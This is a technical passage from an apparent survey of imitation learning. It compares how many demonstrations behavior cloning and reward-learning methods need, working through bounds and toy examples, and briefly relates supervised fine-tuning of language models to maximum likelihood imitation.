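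A learner that copies the teacher where it has data and acts arbitrarily elsewhere loses at most about |S|H²/N reward on average, where |S| is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode and N is the number of demonstrations. Suppose the teacher is in some state at a given step with probability p. The chance that all N demonstrations miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the state adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the chance that a new episode reaches a state with no data at that step. This is less than 0.37/N for any p, so the total over all states is at most proportional to |S|/N. An error at any of the H steps can lose the reward from the rest of the episode, up to H steps, which gives the factor of H².

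Rajaraman and colleagues use the constant 4/9 in place of 0.37. In the walker's world, where an episode has one choice, their bound implies that at most 44% of states should be unseen after 1,000 random demonstrations; the exact figure is 37%. For the grid, with H = 100 as the usual counterpart of γ = 0.99, the bound gives about 7.3 million trajectories for a 10% loss.

They also show that for any learner that doesn't know the dynamics, there is an environment where it can't improve on |S|H²/N by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the learner can ask the teacher for advice along its own path. In the walker's world, by contrast, a learner free to pick its own states could find the cutoff in 10 questions by halving the range each time.

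Knowing the dynamics gives only a limited improvement. With a deterministic teacher, their best method splits the trajectories in half. It copies the teacher in every state that appears in the first half, then uses the second half and the dynamics to match how often the teacher visits the remaining states. Its loss is at most about |S|H^(3/2)/N, which grows more slowly with episode length than the bound without the dynamics but is still proportional to the number of states.

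No learner can avoid that dependence on the number of states, including one that uses IRL. The proof uses an environment where each episode stays in the state where it starts, and only one action, which varies by state, gives any reward. For N demonstrated trajectories, all but one of the |S| states are rare starting points, each with probability 1/(N + 1). About 1/e of the rare states never appear in the data, and there the learner can only guess. With four actions, the expected loss is about 0.28·|S|/N of the total reward, so limiting the loss to 10% with 16,384 states takes about 45,000 trajectories.

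The walker also makes one choice per walk, but those choices all depend on the penalty for mud, while the choices here are unrelated. An IRL learner needs fewer demonstrations because its reward class is small. Inferring a reward does not by itself reduce the number needed.

### The size of the policy class against the size of the reward class

Policy learners can also use structure, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed behavior cloning for an arbitrary policy class Π that contains the teacher's policy. As Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) report in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, about log|Π|/ε trajectories are enough if the teacher is deterministic and the total reward of an episode is at most 1. If the teacher randomizes, the number is about σ²·log|Π|/ε², where σ² is the variance of the teacher's total reward. Neither number grows with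 the length of the episode unless log|Π| does. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) add in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that when Π contains the teacher's policy, the apparent advantage of asking the teacher along the way disappears.

The number of trajectories needed depends on the size of the policy class Π. A class that chooses one action for each of the grid's 16,384 cells has 4^16,384 members, so log|Π| is about 22,700, and a 10% loss takes about 230,000 trajectories. For a class with one action per region, log|Π| is only 89, which would give about 900 trajectories, but this class doesn't contain the teacher's policy, and its learners kept performing worse than the teacher in the grid experiment. For the walker, the class of cutoff rules has 1,001 members, so log|Π| is about 7, and it does contain the teacher's policy.

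Li and colleagues prove a bound of the same kind for a reward learner that does not know the dynamics at the start. Their method is a form of *adversarial imitation learning*, in which the learner improves a reward and a policy in turn. In each round, the learner tries its current policy in the environment, without seeing any reward. It adjusts its candidate reward to favor the teacher's trajectories over its own. It keeps every model of the dynamics that fits all the moves observed so far nearly as well as the best model does. It then plans with the new reward and the most favorable of these models, which encourages it to visit places it knows little about.

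If the true reward and the true dynamics are in the classes it considers, the number of teacher trajectories it needs is about

N ≈ σ²·log|R|/ε² + log|R|/ε

where |R| is the number of rewards needed to approximate the whole reward class. The policy class has dropped out. In exchange, the learner has to explore, and the number of rounds grows with the complexity of the possible dynamics. A known reward class isn't sufficient by itself when the dynamics are unknown, as Viano and colleagues show.

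Which learner has the better guarantee depends on where the randomness comes from. If the teacher randomizes, both bounds grow with 1/ε², and the learner with the smaller class has the better bound. If the teacher is deterministic and the environment is random, cloning needs log|Π|/ε trajectories, while the reward learner still needs σ²·log|R|/ε². For example, a drawbridge that opens at random changes how long the neighbor's rides take, but not which street the neighbor chooses at each crossing. A cloner only has to match those choices, while the reward learner has to estimate how often the neighbor ends up in each place, and the random openings make that estimate noisier. Li and colleagues therefore recommend cloning when the policy class is simple and deterministic and the environment is very random, and learning a reward when the reward class is highly structured.

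The grid has a deterministic teacher and random moves, and cloning can need fewer demonstrations in this kind of problem. Approximating 64 region rewards finely enough takes about 50 values for each, so log|R| is about 64 × log 50 ≈ 250. The variance of a total reward between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. The reward learner then needs at most about 8,800 trajectories, against 230,000 for cloning with one action per cell. Cloning needs fewer if the allowed loss ε is only a few tenths of a percent, because its number grows with 1/ε and the reward learner's with 1/ε². The two numbers are equal at a loss of about half a percent, although the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors that could easily move that point.

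| Learner | What it relies on | Trajectories for the grid, 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Matches feature totals | 64 region features, known dynamics | 9,600 are enough |
| Adversarial imitation (Li and colleagues) | 64 region features, a class of possible dynamics, exploration | about 8,800 are enough, omitting constants |
| Cloning, one action per cell (Foster, Block and Misra) | a class that contains the teacher's policy | about 230,000 are enough, omitting constants |
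| Cloning, one action per cell and time step (Rajaraman and colleagues) | nothing | 7.3 million are enough |
| Any learner, arbitrary reward (Rajaraman and colleagues) | known dynamics | about 45,000 are necessary in the worst environment of this size |

The reward learner's weak point is its 1/ε² dependence. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes it by changing the objective to penalize large rewards, in proportion to the reward squared, and policies that stray from a reference policy. The paper proves that the gap between teacher and learner on this penalized objective shrinks like 1/K + 1/N, with K rounds of exploration and N teacher trajectories. About 1/ε of each is therefore enough for a gap of ε, even if the teacher randomizes.

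A reward with a single adjustable number r, between −1 and 1, shows how a penalty can reduce the error. Suppose sampling error makes the teacher look better by e per unit of r. Without a penalty, the learner sets r to its limit and the error is e. With a penalty of αr²/2, the best choice is r = e/α and the error is e²/(2α). Since e is typically about 1/√N, the penalty reduces the error from about 1/√N to about 1/(2αN).

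By the same formula, a person who cares about the unpenalized reward has to make α roughly as small as ε, and then the error is below ε only if N is about 1/ε² again. Zhou and colleagues prove their guarantee for fixed penalties and present it as a complement to the lower bounds for ordinary imitation, which it doesn't contradict. They also point out that exploration isn't always necessary, since cloning can succeed without it.

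### A test that varies the reward class

Li and colleagues tested how the reward class affects learning on a 9 × 9 grid with a reward only in the top right corner. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and moves went in the intended direction 65% of the time. Each learner had one teacher trajectory. The cloner copied the teacher's actions in the states the trajectory visited and moved at random elsewhere. The reward learner assigned a reward of 1 to the state-action pairs in the trajectory and 0 to the rest, then improved its policy by trial and error. To shrink the reward class, the researchers made all cells in an n × n block share one reward, with n from 1 to 4.

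With n = 1 the reward learner did about as well as the cloner, but with larger blocks it did much better and approached the best possible score. A plausible reason is that with larger blocks one trajectory shows that whole blocks are good, so the learner still has a goal when a failed move takes it off the teacher's path. In a separate test with blocks of 4, the reward learner also beat the cloner at all four levels of randomness tested.

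The result agrees with the theory, but it is a modest test. The experiment always used one demonstration, so it doesn't measure how many each learner needs. The reward learner was simplified, with a fixed rule for assigning rewards. The number of blocks, ⌈9/n⌉², is 81, 25, 9 and 9 for n = 1 to 4, so going from n = 3 to n = 4 doesn't shrink the class.

Li and colleagues also tested whether rewards are simpler than policies, using neural networks in what appears from the scores to be Walker2d, a simulated walking task. Halving the width of the reward network, or removing one of its two layers, barely changed the score of about 4,170, but reducing the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer cut it to 705. They took this as support for the claim that the reward class is much less complex. Their own cloning baseline weakens this evidence, because it used two layers of 256 units and scored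 2,697 on Walker2d. A network of that size can therefore represent a much better policy than the one that scored 705, and the small policy network probably failed because it was harder to train.

### Why comparing upper bounds is not enough

Every row of the table except the last gives an upper bound, a number of trajectories that is always enough but may be far more than a learner needs. For example, an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell contains an environment meant to show how a copier's errors build up over an episode, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning solves it perfectly after one trajectory. The 230,000 in the table is therefore no evidence that a cloner would fail on the grid with 10,000 trajectories.

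To prove that reward learners need fewer demonstrations, one has to show that the policy learner fails below some number of demonstrations on problems where the reward learner succeeds with fewer. This failure is simple to show for a table learner. After 20 random demonstrations in the walker's world, it can only guess in 98% of the states, and a better analysis could not reduce that percentage.

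The 45,000 in the last row is also a true lower bound, and it is larger than the 9,600 in the first row. But the 45,000 is for arbitrary rewards and the 9,600 is for rewards with 64 features, so the comparison proves that the features help. It leaves open whether a policy learner could use them equally well.

For policy learners with a well-chosen class, the lower bounds are much weaker. Foster, Block and Misra prove bounds of about 1/ε for deterministic teachers and σ²/ε² for teachers who randomize, and Li and colleagues prove σ²/ε² even when the learner can explore. None of these bounds grows with the size of the policy class or the reward class, although the argument for the reward learner depends entirely on log|R| being smaller than log|Π|. Li and colleagues say that proving a lower bound containing either logarithm is still an open problem, even for environments with finitely many states.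 They presumably mean the 1/ε² regime, since the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues for deterministic teachers does grow with the number of states.

These results thus prove that learners that treat states as unrelated need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, while for learners that know the dynamics and a few features, a number that doesn't depend on the number of states is enough. They don't show that the best policy learner needs more random demonstrations than the best reward learner.

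## Could a policy be taught from just as few demonstrations?

So far we have mainly compared the reward learner with the table learner, which assumes nothing about how states relate to each other. For a fair comparison, the policy learner needs assumptions as strong as the reward learner's.

### A cloner with a cutoff rule

In the walker's world, a cloner that considers only cutoff rules ("take the detour if it is shorter than c steps") learns the whole policy from the demonstrations in states 300 and 301, without estimating a reward or planning.

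Like the reward learner, it has a short list of hypotheses. There are 1,001 different cutoff rules, while the table learner has to choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies.

We can make such a list from any reward class by planning once for each reward and writing down the best policy. If every reward has only one best policy, the list has no more policies than there are rewards, and it may have far fewer. For instance, the mud cost could be any positive number, but all those costs together produce only 1,001 policies. When a flawless teacher's demonstration contradicts a reward, it also contradicts that reward's policy, so a cloner that picks from this list needs no more demonstrations than the reward learner.

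Someone still has to give the cloner the list of detour lengths. Suppose the states were numbered at random, so that the detour from state 17 might take 900 steps. The reward learner can look up the length on its map, but the cloner can use the cutoff rule only if it receives that length as an input. This is easy to supply in a world with one choice per walk. On the neighbor's ride to work, the cloner would need the total reward of the best route through each street, which is exactly what planning computes. A reward can thus be a compact way to specify a small policy class, even where it doesn't make the demonstrations more informative.

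### Two boards out of 15,624

Bharti and colleagues show how few demonstrations a policy learner may need in a game called "pick the right diamond." A board has n slots, and each slot is empty or holds one of four kinds of diamond, each with a different number of edges. The player should take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost one if several tie. There are 5ⁿ − 1 possible boards with at least one diamond, or 15,624 for six slots. A table learner, which learns the move for each board separately, would have to see all of them.

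The paper's linear cloner scores each action as w·φ(s,a) and takes the one with the highest score. The two entries of φ are the slot's number and the number of edges on the diamond in that slot (zero if the slot is empty). The cloner keeps every pair of weights that scores each demonstrated action strictly higher than every other action on the same board. It may act on any of these pairs, so the teacher must eliminate every pair that would make a mistake on any board.

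Two boards do this.

- The first has a six-edged diamond in slot 1, a five-edged diamond in slot 6 and nothing in between. The teacher takes slot 1. Compared with slot 6, this choice is five slots further left and has one more edge, so w₂ − 5w₁ > 0.
- The second has two six-edged diamonds, in slots 5 and 6. The teacher takes slot 6, so w₁ > 0.

To see why nothing else is needed, take any correct choice on any board and compare it with a rival. Let d be the chosen slot's number minus the rival's, and let e be the number of extra edges. On six slots, d is at least −5, and if e is zero, then d is positive because of the tie rule. The learner has to get d·w₁ + e·w₂ > 0, and this sum can be rewritten as

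d·w₁ + e·w₂ = e·(w₂ − 5w₁) + (d + 5e)·w₁

Neither e nor d + 5e can be negative, and at least one is positive. The two demonstrations make the quantities multiplied by e and d + 5e both positive, so the whole sum is positive. With 20 slots there are about 95 trillion boards, and two demonstrations are still enough, by the same argument with 19 in place of 5.

The general argument uses the same kind of sum. Each comparison between a correct action and a rival gives a vector of feature differences, such as (−5, 1) for the first board. All the sums of these vectors with nonnegative multipliers form a cone. Its outermost directions, the *extreme rays*, are those that no such sum of the other directions can produce. Bharti and colleagues prove that a set of demonstrations teaches the policy if and only if it supplies a vector on every extreme ray. These rays correspond to the faces of the region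 of acceptable weights in Brown and Niekum's method for reward learners.

In the diamond game, the same two weights can serve as a score or as a reward. If every pick has to take a diamond and later picks count for less, the best order is from the highest reward to the lowest, so treating the weights as a reward would lead to the same picks.

The saving also remains when the teacher draws boards at random. With diamonds of three to six edges, 353 of the 15,624 boards supply the first comparison and about half supply the second, so the teacher needs about 44 boards on average.

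As with rewards, though, having few features doesn't guarantee a small teaching set. In a second problem, the "polygon tower," Bharti and colleagues use three features and states numbered from 2 to n. The comparisons in state s point to the corners of a regular polygon with s corners. Showing state 12 makes states 2, 3, 4 and 6 unnecessary, because a twelve-sided polygon has all their corners. A state is unnecessary only if another state is a multiple of it, so the teacher has to show every state above n/2. (Their proposition reverses the divisibility condition, but the proof has it right.) With n = 44, that means 22 of the 43 states.

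*On the Complexity of Teaching a Family of Linear Behavior Cloning Learners* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, looks for one set of demonstrations that teaches every linear cloner whose weights fit the data. Cloners differ in which of the fitting weights they prefer. A support vector machine, for example, picks the weights that separate the actions by the widest margin. A teacher who knows the learner is a support vector machine can teach it with two examples, but other learners may draw the wrong conclusion from the same two. To teach every cloner, the teacher only has to satisfy the learner that keeps every fitting pair of weights, since all the others keep some subset of them.

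They tested this on a programming exercise in which the learner assembles code blocks to steer a turtle through a maze. For a 5 × 5 maze, the learner has five blocks to choose from, and the best teaching set shows each block once. A support vector machine, a perceptron and a logistic regression trained on that set all learned the policy without error. Earlier work had shown that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard, but the 2024 version shows that the best set is easy to find when there are only two actions, as in the walker's world, because each state supplies only one comparison.

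Bharti and colleagues conclude that cloners are arguably the most natural learners for a helpful teacher, because they don't have to plan. They also note that their cloners can learn only deterministic policies and that the teacher must be able to present any state it likes. The features deserve the same suspicion as a reward learner's, because slot number and number of edges are exactly what the rule depends on, and a learner without them would need many more boards. Still, these results show that comparing a reward learner with a table learner can't establish an advantage for rewards.

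### When many actions are equally good

The argument about matching lists depended on every reward having only one best policy. Suppose instead that two tracks cross the walker's field, one to the north and one to the south, each with 100 cells of mud. In each of the 700 states where crossing is best, the teacher chooses between the tracks arbitrarily. One mud cost then allows 2⁷⁰⁰ optimal policies, a number with more than 200 digits.

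The reward learner still needs only the demonstrations in states 300 and 301. A cloner that tries to reproduce the teacher's behavior must learn which track the teacher takes in each of 700 unrelated states. A cloner that considers only policies of the form "cutoff, then the north track" has few to choose from, but the teacher's policy isn't among them, and the first walk on the south track contradicts all those that remain. Telling the cloner that the tracks are interchangeable could fix this, but that is information about what the teacher cares about, and therefore about the reward.

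Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. In their setting, a question may have many correct answers, and the learner gives one. The learner sees m questions, each with one correct answer from a teacher. It then has to answer new questions about as well as the teacher, but it doesn't have to give the same answers.

They compare the assumption that the teacher's policy belongs to a small policy class Π with the assumption that the true reward, which specifies the correct answers, belongs to a small reward class R. Under the second assumption, the teacher may choose among the correct answers in any way.

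If the teacher is always right, the assumption about rewards is weaker than the one about policies. For each policy in a class Π, we can define a reward that is 1 for every answer the policy ever gives and 0 for the rest. The resulting reward class is no larger than Π, and it is good enough to learn from. Every answer the teacher ever gives is correct, so a learner that gives one of the teacher's answers 95% of the time scores at most 5 percentage points below the best possible.

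The conversion doesn't work in reverse. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each. A single reward function specifies which answers are correct, but a teacher who always gives the same correct answer to a given question could be following any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies. If the teacher may also pick uniformly at random from any subset of the correct answers, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. Each additional question multiplies these counts. If the teacher may use any probabilities, there are infinitely many policies.

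### How fitting the teacher's answers can fail

The usual way to clone a teacher is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues show two ways this can fail with a class of just two rewards. Both can happen to a waiter who is learning what a regular guest can eat by watching an experienced colleague who always serves something suitable.

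In the first case, there is a new menu every evening, with one plain dish and one spicy dish. The two hypotheses are that the guest eats only plain food and that the guest eats everything. The first is true, so the colleague always serves the plain dish. The waiter considers every policy that would be flawless under either hypothesis. One such policy is "plain on the menus I've seen, spicy on all the others", which would be flawless for a guest who eats everything. It also fits the demonstrations perfectly, but if there are 100 times as many menus as demonstrations, it serves the guest correctly on at most 1% of menus. "Always plain" fits equally well, so the waiter might happen to choose it, but has no reason based on likelihood to prefer it.

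The trouble here is that the policy class is infinite even though there are only two hypotheses about the guest. An obvious repair is to keep one policy per hypothesis, the one that picks at random from all suitable dishes. This can fail too. Suppose there is one menu with 20 dishes, and the guest can eat either

- rice and nine fish dishes, or
- rice and ten vegetable dishes.

The vegetable hypothesis is true, and the colleague always serves rice. A random choice lands on rice with probability 1/10 under the fish hypothesis and 1/11 under the vegetable hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1.1 in favor of fish after one evening and 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, after 50. More data makes the waiter more confident in the wrong hypothesis. A waiter who then picks at random from rice and fish is right one time in ten, while serving rice would have been right every time.

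The mistake comes from the assumption about how the colleague chooses. A waiter who knew that the colleague prefers safe choices would have avoided it, but would then need a good model of the colleague's habits as well as of the guest's diet. Joshi and colleagues still show that, with about log|R|/ε demonstrations, the random-choice policy with the highest likelihood gives at least one correct answer a probability of 1/κ or more on all but a fraction ε of questions. Here κ is the largest number of correct answers any reward allows, so the guarantee is a decent start when κ is 2 but of little use when κ is a million.

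### Hedging between rewards

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose does not settle on one reward. It gives each reward in the class a weight of 1 at the start, and each reward "votes" with its weight for all the answers it counts as correct. The learner gives the answer with the most votes. Then it sees the teacher's answer, without ever finding out whether its own was correct, and adjusts the weights:

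- A reward that counts the teacher's answer as wrong drops to zero.
- A reward that counts both answers as correct keeps its weight.
- A reward that counts the teacher's answer as correct and the learner's as wrong doubles its weight.

Suppose the guest has one of four possible diets, and the true one is diet 4. On the first evening, diets 1, 2 and 3 allow the soup, and diets 1 and 4 allow the salad. The soup wins by three votes to two, so the waiter brings it, but the guest can't eat it. The colleague would have served the salad, which rules out diets 2 and 3. Diet 1 keeps its weight of 1, and diet 4's weight rises to 2. On the second evening, diet 1 allows only the pasta and diet 4 only the rice, so the waiter brings the rice. With equal weights, the two dishes would have tied.

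The doubling limits the number of mistakes. The learner chose the answer with the most votes, so the rewards that support only the learner's answer have at least as much total weight as those that support only the teacher's. The update removes all the weight of the first group and adds at most that much to the second, so the total never exceeds its starting value of |R|. The true reward's weight never drops to zero, because the teacher's answers are always correct, and it doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With four diets, the waiter makes at most two mistakes, no matter how many evenings there are.

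A simpler learner that gives every surviving reward an equal vote lacks this protection, because each demonstration might eliminate only one reward. For some classes of a million rewards, it makes about half a million mistakes, while the learner that doubles weights makes at most 20.

To get a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the m demonstrations once, keeps the policy it had at each step, and picks one of these at random for each new question. For a teacher who is always right, Joshi and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

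(16·log|R| + 12·log(2/δ)) / m

A class of a million rewards then needs about 3,800 demonstrations for a loss of at most 10% with 95% certainty, and a class of a trillion needs about 7,000. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers or the number of correct ones. If the teacher makes mistakes, the bound gains a term that shrinks only like 1/√m, multiplied by the square root of the teacher's shortfall.

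For a teacher who is always right, the comparison looks like this:

| What the learner can assume | Maximum likelihood | Hedging between rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's policy is in a small class Π | about log\|Π\|/ε demonstrations are enough | about log\|Π\|/ε are enough |
| The true reward is in a small class R | may fail with any number | about log\|R\|/ε are enough |

The entry for maximum likelihood with a small policy class agrees with Foster, Block and Misra's bound for cloning. Hedging isn't new either. Joshi and colleagues point out that Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method can be adapted to this setting, with a loss that shrinks like 1/√m even for a perfect teacher.

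This hardly counts as learning the reward. In the example with the 20 dishes, the hedging learner serves rice because both hypotheses allow it, and it cannot learn from any number of evenings with rice whether the guest eats fish or vegetables. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish their method from IRL in the strict sense of recovering a reward that explains the teacher, which they consider impossible from demonstrations alone.

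Cloning, however, can be impossible even when there is nothing to learn about the reward. Suppose the guest eats everything, and the waiter knows it. The waiter needs no demonstrations to choose a dish the guest will eat, but cloning the colleague requires predicting which of two dishes the colleague will serve. If there are twice as many menus as demonstrations and the colleague's choices follow no pattern, the waiter has not seen at least half the menus and can only guess the colleague's choices on them.

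These results cover tasks with one decision per question. They also apply to tasks with many steps if each action has only one possible outcome, since the learner can then treat the whole sequence of actions as one long answer. The problem is harder when outcomes are random and their probabilities are unknown.

### Language models and written answers

In language model training, many answers to a prompt can be equally good. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers show a model prompts with answers that people have written, and adjust the model to make those answers more likely. This is maximum likelihood, applied one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each prompt is a question in Joshi and colleagues' sense, and the whole written answer is a single action.

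A written solution to a math problem is one of many good ones. If it has 30 places where the writer could have chosen between two equally good wordings, that solution alone has about a billion versions, all worth full marks. *RASFT* (2026) raises the same concern about fine-tuning for reasoning tasks, where the standard method trains a model to imitate an expert's solution and gives every token equal weight, even though the solution shows only one possible path.

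*GFT* (2026) makes the implicit reward explicit. Let y* be the written answer to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability that the model writes y. The fine-tuning update equals the update from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) with this reward:

r(x,y) = 1 if y = y*, and 0 otherwise

Each sampled answer has to be weighted by 1/π(y|x). This weight cancels the probability π(y*|x) that the model writes y*, leaving only the push that makes y* more likely. Fine-tuning therefore amounts to assuming that the written answer is the only correct one, as if the waiter concluded that the guest eats nothing but rice. That assumption does no harm on a menu the waiter has already seen, but it gives no guidance about which features of a dish matter on a new one.

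Joshi and colleagues suggest that developers should consider learning methods that aim for a correct answer directly instead of for the writer's distribution of answers. Their theory supports the idea, but there are several gaps between it and a working method:

- **Computation.** A direct implementation stores a weight for every reward in the class. A reward model with N parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2³²ᴺ possible settings, so the method can't run as written.
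- **Size.** For a reward model with a billion parameters, the bound above asks for about five trillion demonstrations at a 10% loss. A policy model of the same size has an equally long list of settings. The advantage of the reward class is then only that it doesn't have to contain the writer's habits, and nobody has measured how much that is worth.
- **Pretraining.** Before fine-tuning, a language model has already read a great deal of text, which probably teaches it that many wordings are interchangeable. The theory starts from a learner without this knowledge. Joshi and colleagues list its importance as an open question.

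They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether hedging would beat ordinary fine-tuning in practice. Their limit on mistakes is lower when a learner may submit several answers and only the best one counts, as when a program can be tested before use. With k attempts, the limit falls from log₂|R| to logₖ₊₁|R|, so three attempts halve it.

The analysis so far assumes a finite list of rewards. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies more generally which classes are learnable when each example reveals only one of its correct answers. It also considers learners that see all the correct answers or can have a proposed answer checked. With infinitely many possible answers, the natural extension of the standard measure of learnability no longer gives the right criterion, and the paper introduces a new one.

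### When the policy is the shorter description

A reward is not always a shorter description than a policy. Ng and Russell, as quoted by Rawat and Rust, say only that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior."

Suppose the walker again has 1,000 starting places, but each now has its own left and right paths, over ground that occurs nowhere else, so the 2,000 paths have unrelated costs. The right path happens to be better everywhere, so the teacher always goes right. A cloner that considers only "always go left" and "always go right" needs one demonstration. A reward learner with a separate unknown cost for each path learns from each demonstration only that the right path from that starting place is no worse than the left one, so it needs 1,000 demonstrations, as many as a table learner. Similarly, "stop at a red light" is a short rule, but the reasons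 for it include the movements of other cars, the risk of injury, the fines and the delay to everyone else.

A reward learner could avoid this problem by using a different class of rewards. A reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left also explains the teacher's behavior, and one demonstration is enough to choose between it and its opposite. The conversion by Joshi and colleagues shows that this always works for an optimal teacher, because any policy class has a matching reward class that is no larger. So a reward learner can manage with as few demonstrations as a policy learner, provided its rewards can depend directly on the action. But a reward for going right only restates the policy. It contains nothing about mud, distance or anything else that makes the right path better, so it doesn't help if the right-hand paths flood.

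*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) recommends choosing between cloning and IRL by which describes the desired behavior most compactly, and adds that this depends entirely on the problem. But the designer has to choose before seeing most of the behavior. If the left path is better in one of the 1,000 places, the cloner with two rules will still go right there, and no demonstration from anywhere else will reveal the mistake.

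## What must the learner already know about its environment?

So far in the walker's world, the learner has always known where each action leads. Its map showed the length of every detour, and it inferred the one missing number from the teacher's choices in states 300 and 301. Now suppose that each of the 1,000 starting places has two unmarked gates, left and right. One opens onto the field and the other onto the detour, and which is which varies between places without any pattern. The learner still knows the length of every detour, and now it also knows the penalty for a mud cell.

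The learner therefore knows that the detour is better in state 17 and the mud is better in state 950, but not which gate to take in either state. If the teacher takes the left gate in state 300, the learner finds out where the gates lead only in that state. Like a table learner, it needs a demonstration in every state. After 20 random demonstrations, it has to guess at random in about 98% of the states and loses about 142 per walk, the same as the table learner, even though it knows the reward perfectly.

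### Knowing the reward exactly is not enough

Viano and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their learner knows the reward exactly. In each round, it starts in a random state and acts for one episode using any policy. It sees the states it visits but no rewards, and it may ask the teacher what to do in each of those states. Episodes last only two steps, and only the starting state is random. Even so, in some environments every such learner needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by ε, the loss it may incur.

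These environments resemble the unmarked gates. There is one common starting place and X rare ones, and each rare one has probability 4ε/X. In every rare place, one of two actions leads to an end state with reward 1 and the other to an end state with reward 0. The learner knows which end states are good but can't tell from the reward which action leads to them.

Take X = 1,000 and an allowed loss of 0.1. Each rare place then has a probability of 0.0004, and together they account for 40% of the starts. One visit is enough to learn the right action in a place, whether the learner asks the teacher or simply tries an action and sees where it ends up. In a place it has never visited, it guesses wrong half the time. After n rounds its expected loss is therefore

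0.4 × ½ × (1 − 0.0004)ⁿ

which falls to 0.1 after about 1,730 rounds. The general formula in the proof, X/(8ε), is a little looser and gives 1,250.

Each round uses practice in the environment and may also use questions to the teacher. The theorem therefore implies that at least one of the two must grow with the number of states, but it doesn't show that the questions must. In this example, the learner could ignore the teacher and try all the gates itself. This fits the bound by Li and colleagues for adversarial imitation, where the number of demonstrations grows with log|R| and the amount of practice grows with the complexity of the dynamics. A learner with only one candidate reward has log|R| = 0, so it needs only practice.

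Partial knowledge of the dynamics also helps. The exact statement of the corollary uses the smaller of the number of states and the logarithm of the number of possible environments. With no pattern in the gates, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so the logarithm doesn't help. If the learner knew that the detour is behind the left gate up to some state and behind the right gate from there on, only 1,001 arrangements would remain.

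The result depends on having at least two steps. Joshi and colleagues showed that a small reward class is enough when there is one decision per question, because the action doesn't lead to another state. The result also doesn't apply to a language model writing an answer, because the learner knows the dynamics from the start. The state is the text so far, and the next state is the same text with one more token.

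### What the teacher's value function adds

The learner at the gates lacks a link between actions and their consequences. One object that contains this link is the *teacher's value function*, Q(s,a), which is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and following the teacher's policy from then on. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, it equals w·μ(s,a), the quantity in the inequalities that define a teaching set. It satisfies

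Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the expected total for following the teacher from the next state s′. The dynamics p are therefore already folded into it. If the left gate in state 17 leads to the detour, then Q(17, left) = −17 and Q(17, right) = −300.5. A learner with this function can pick the left gate without a map and without planning.

Someone has to supply that information, though. For the environments in the proof, a value class that always contains the right function must include one function for each possible arrangement of the gates, and the logarithm of its size grows with X again, so a value class saves demonstrations only where the designer can keep it small.

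Viano and colleagues construct a case where the learner needs only a very small class of value functions. The learner sees a string of n bits, and a complicated code hides one relevant bit in it, much as a busy background can hide a simple fact in a robot's camera image. Of the three actions, two are safe and equally good, and the third ruins the episode. The teacher decodes the hidden bit and uses it to choose between the two safe actions. With 20 bits, a policy class that contains the teacher for every possible code must contain more than 2^1,000,000 policies. The value function is the same for every code, because both safe actions are worth 1/2 and the third is worth 0.

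This extends the point about equally good actions to teachers who aren't optimal, since the teacher here also chooses poorly in the second step and collects only half of the possible reward. However, it overstates the cloner's difficulties. Always taking the first action is optimal for every code, so a cloner that didn't have to reproduce the teacher's choices could follow that single rule, as the paper acknowledges.

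### Why recordings of the teacher are not enough

Suppose the walker comes to a fork, where it can take the road home or a path that ends at two gates. One gate leads home with no added penalty, and the other leads into a ditch, with a penalty of 1. The teacher always takes the road, but it knows which gate is safe. Its value function gives the road and the path the same value, because the teacher would choose the safe gate if it took the path.

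The learner considers two value functions, one for each gate that might be the safe one. The road is no better than the path under either one, so it takes the path half the time. It has to guess at the gates, because no demonstration shows them. On average it ends up in the ditch on a quarter of its walks, however many demonstrations it has. Viano and colleagues prove this for all learners that turn values into action probabilities in the usual ways. A cloner takes the road after one demonstration.

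The reason is visible in a formula called the performance difference lemma. The gap between the teacher's total reward and the learner's is

J(teacher) − J(learner) = Σₕ E[ Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, learner's action) ]

with one term for each step h and an average over the states s that *the learner* reaches at that step. Recordings show the teacher's actions in the states that the teacher reaches. To estimate the formula, the learner has to go where its own policy takes it and ask the teacher there. At the fork, one question at the gates is enough.

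Cloning also fails when there are more starting places. Suppose the walker can start at any of 1,000 places, each with two unmarked exits, one leading to the road and the other to the path with the two gates. There are still only two value functions to choose between, but a learner that has only recordings must see nearly every place to find out which exit leads to the road. Viano and colleagues prove that, in an environment of this type, every learner limited to recordings needs a number proportional to the number of states divided by ε. A learner that can ask one question at the gates can take either exit.

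Their algorithm for learning this way, called OVI, works through the episode one step at a time:

1. It runs the policy it has learned for the earlier steps many times and asks the teacher for an action in each state it reaches.
2. It finds the value function in its class under which the teacher's actions beat its own by the widest margin.
3. It shifts probability toward the actions that this value function rates highly, and returns to the second step.
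4. After many repetitions, it averages its policies and moves on to the next step of the episode.

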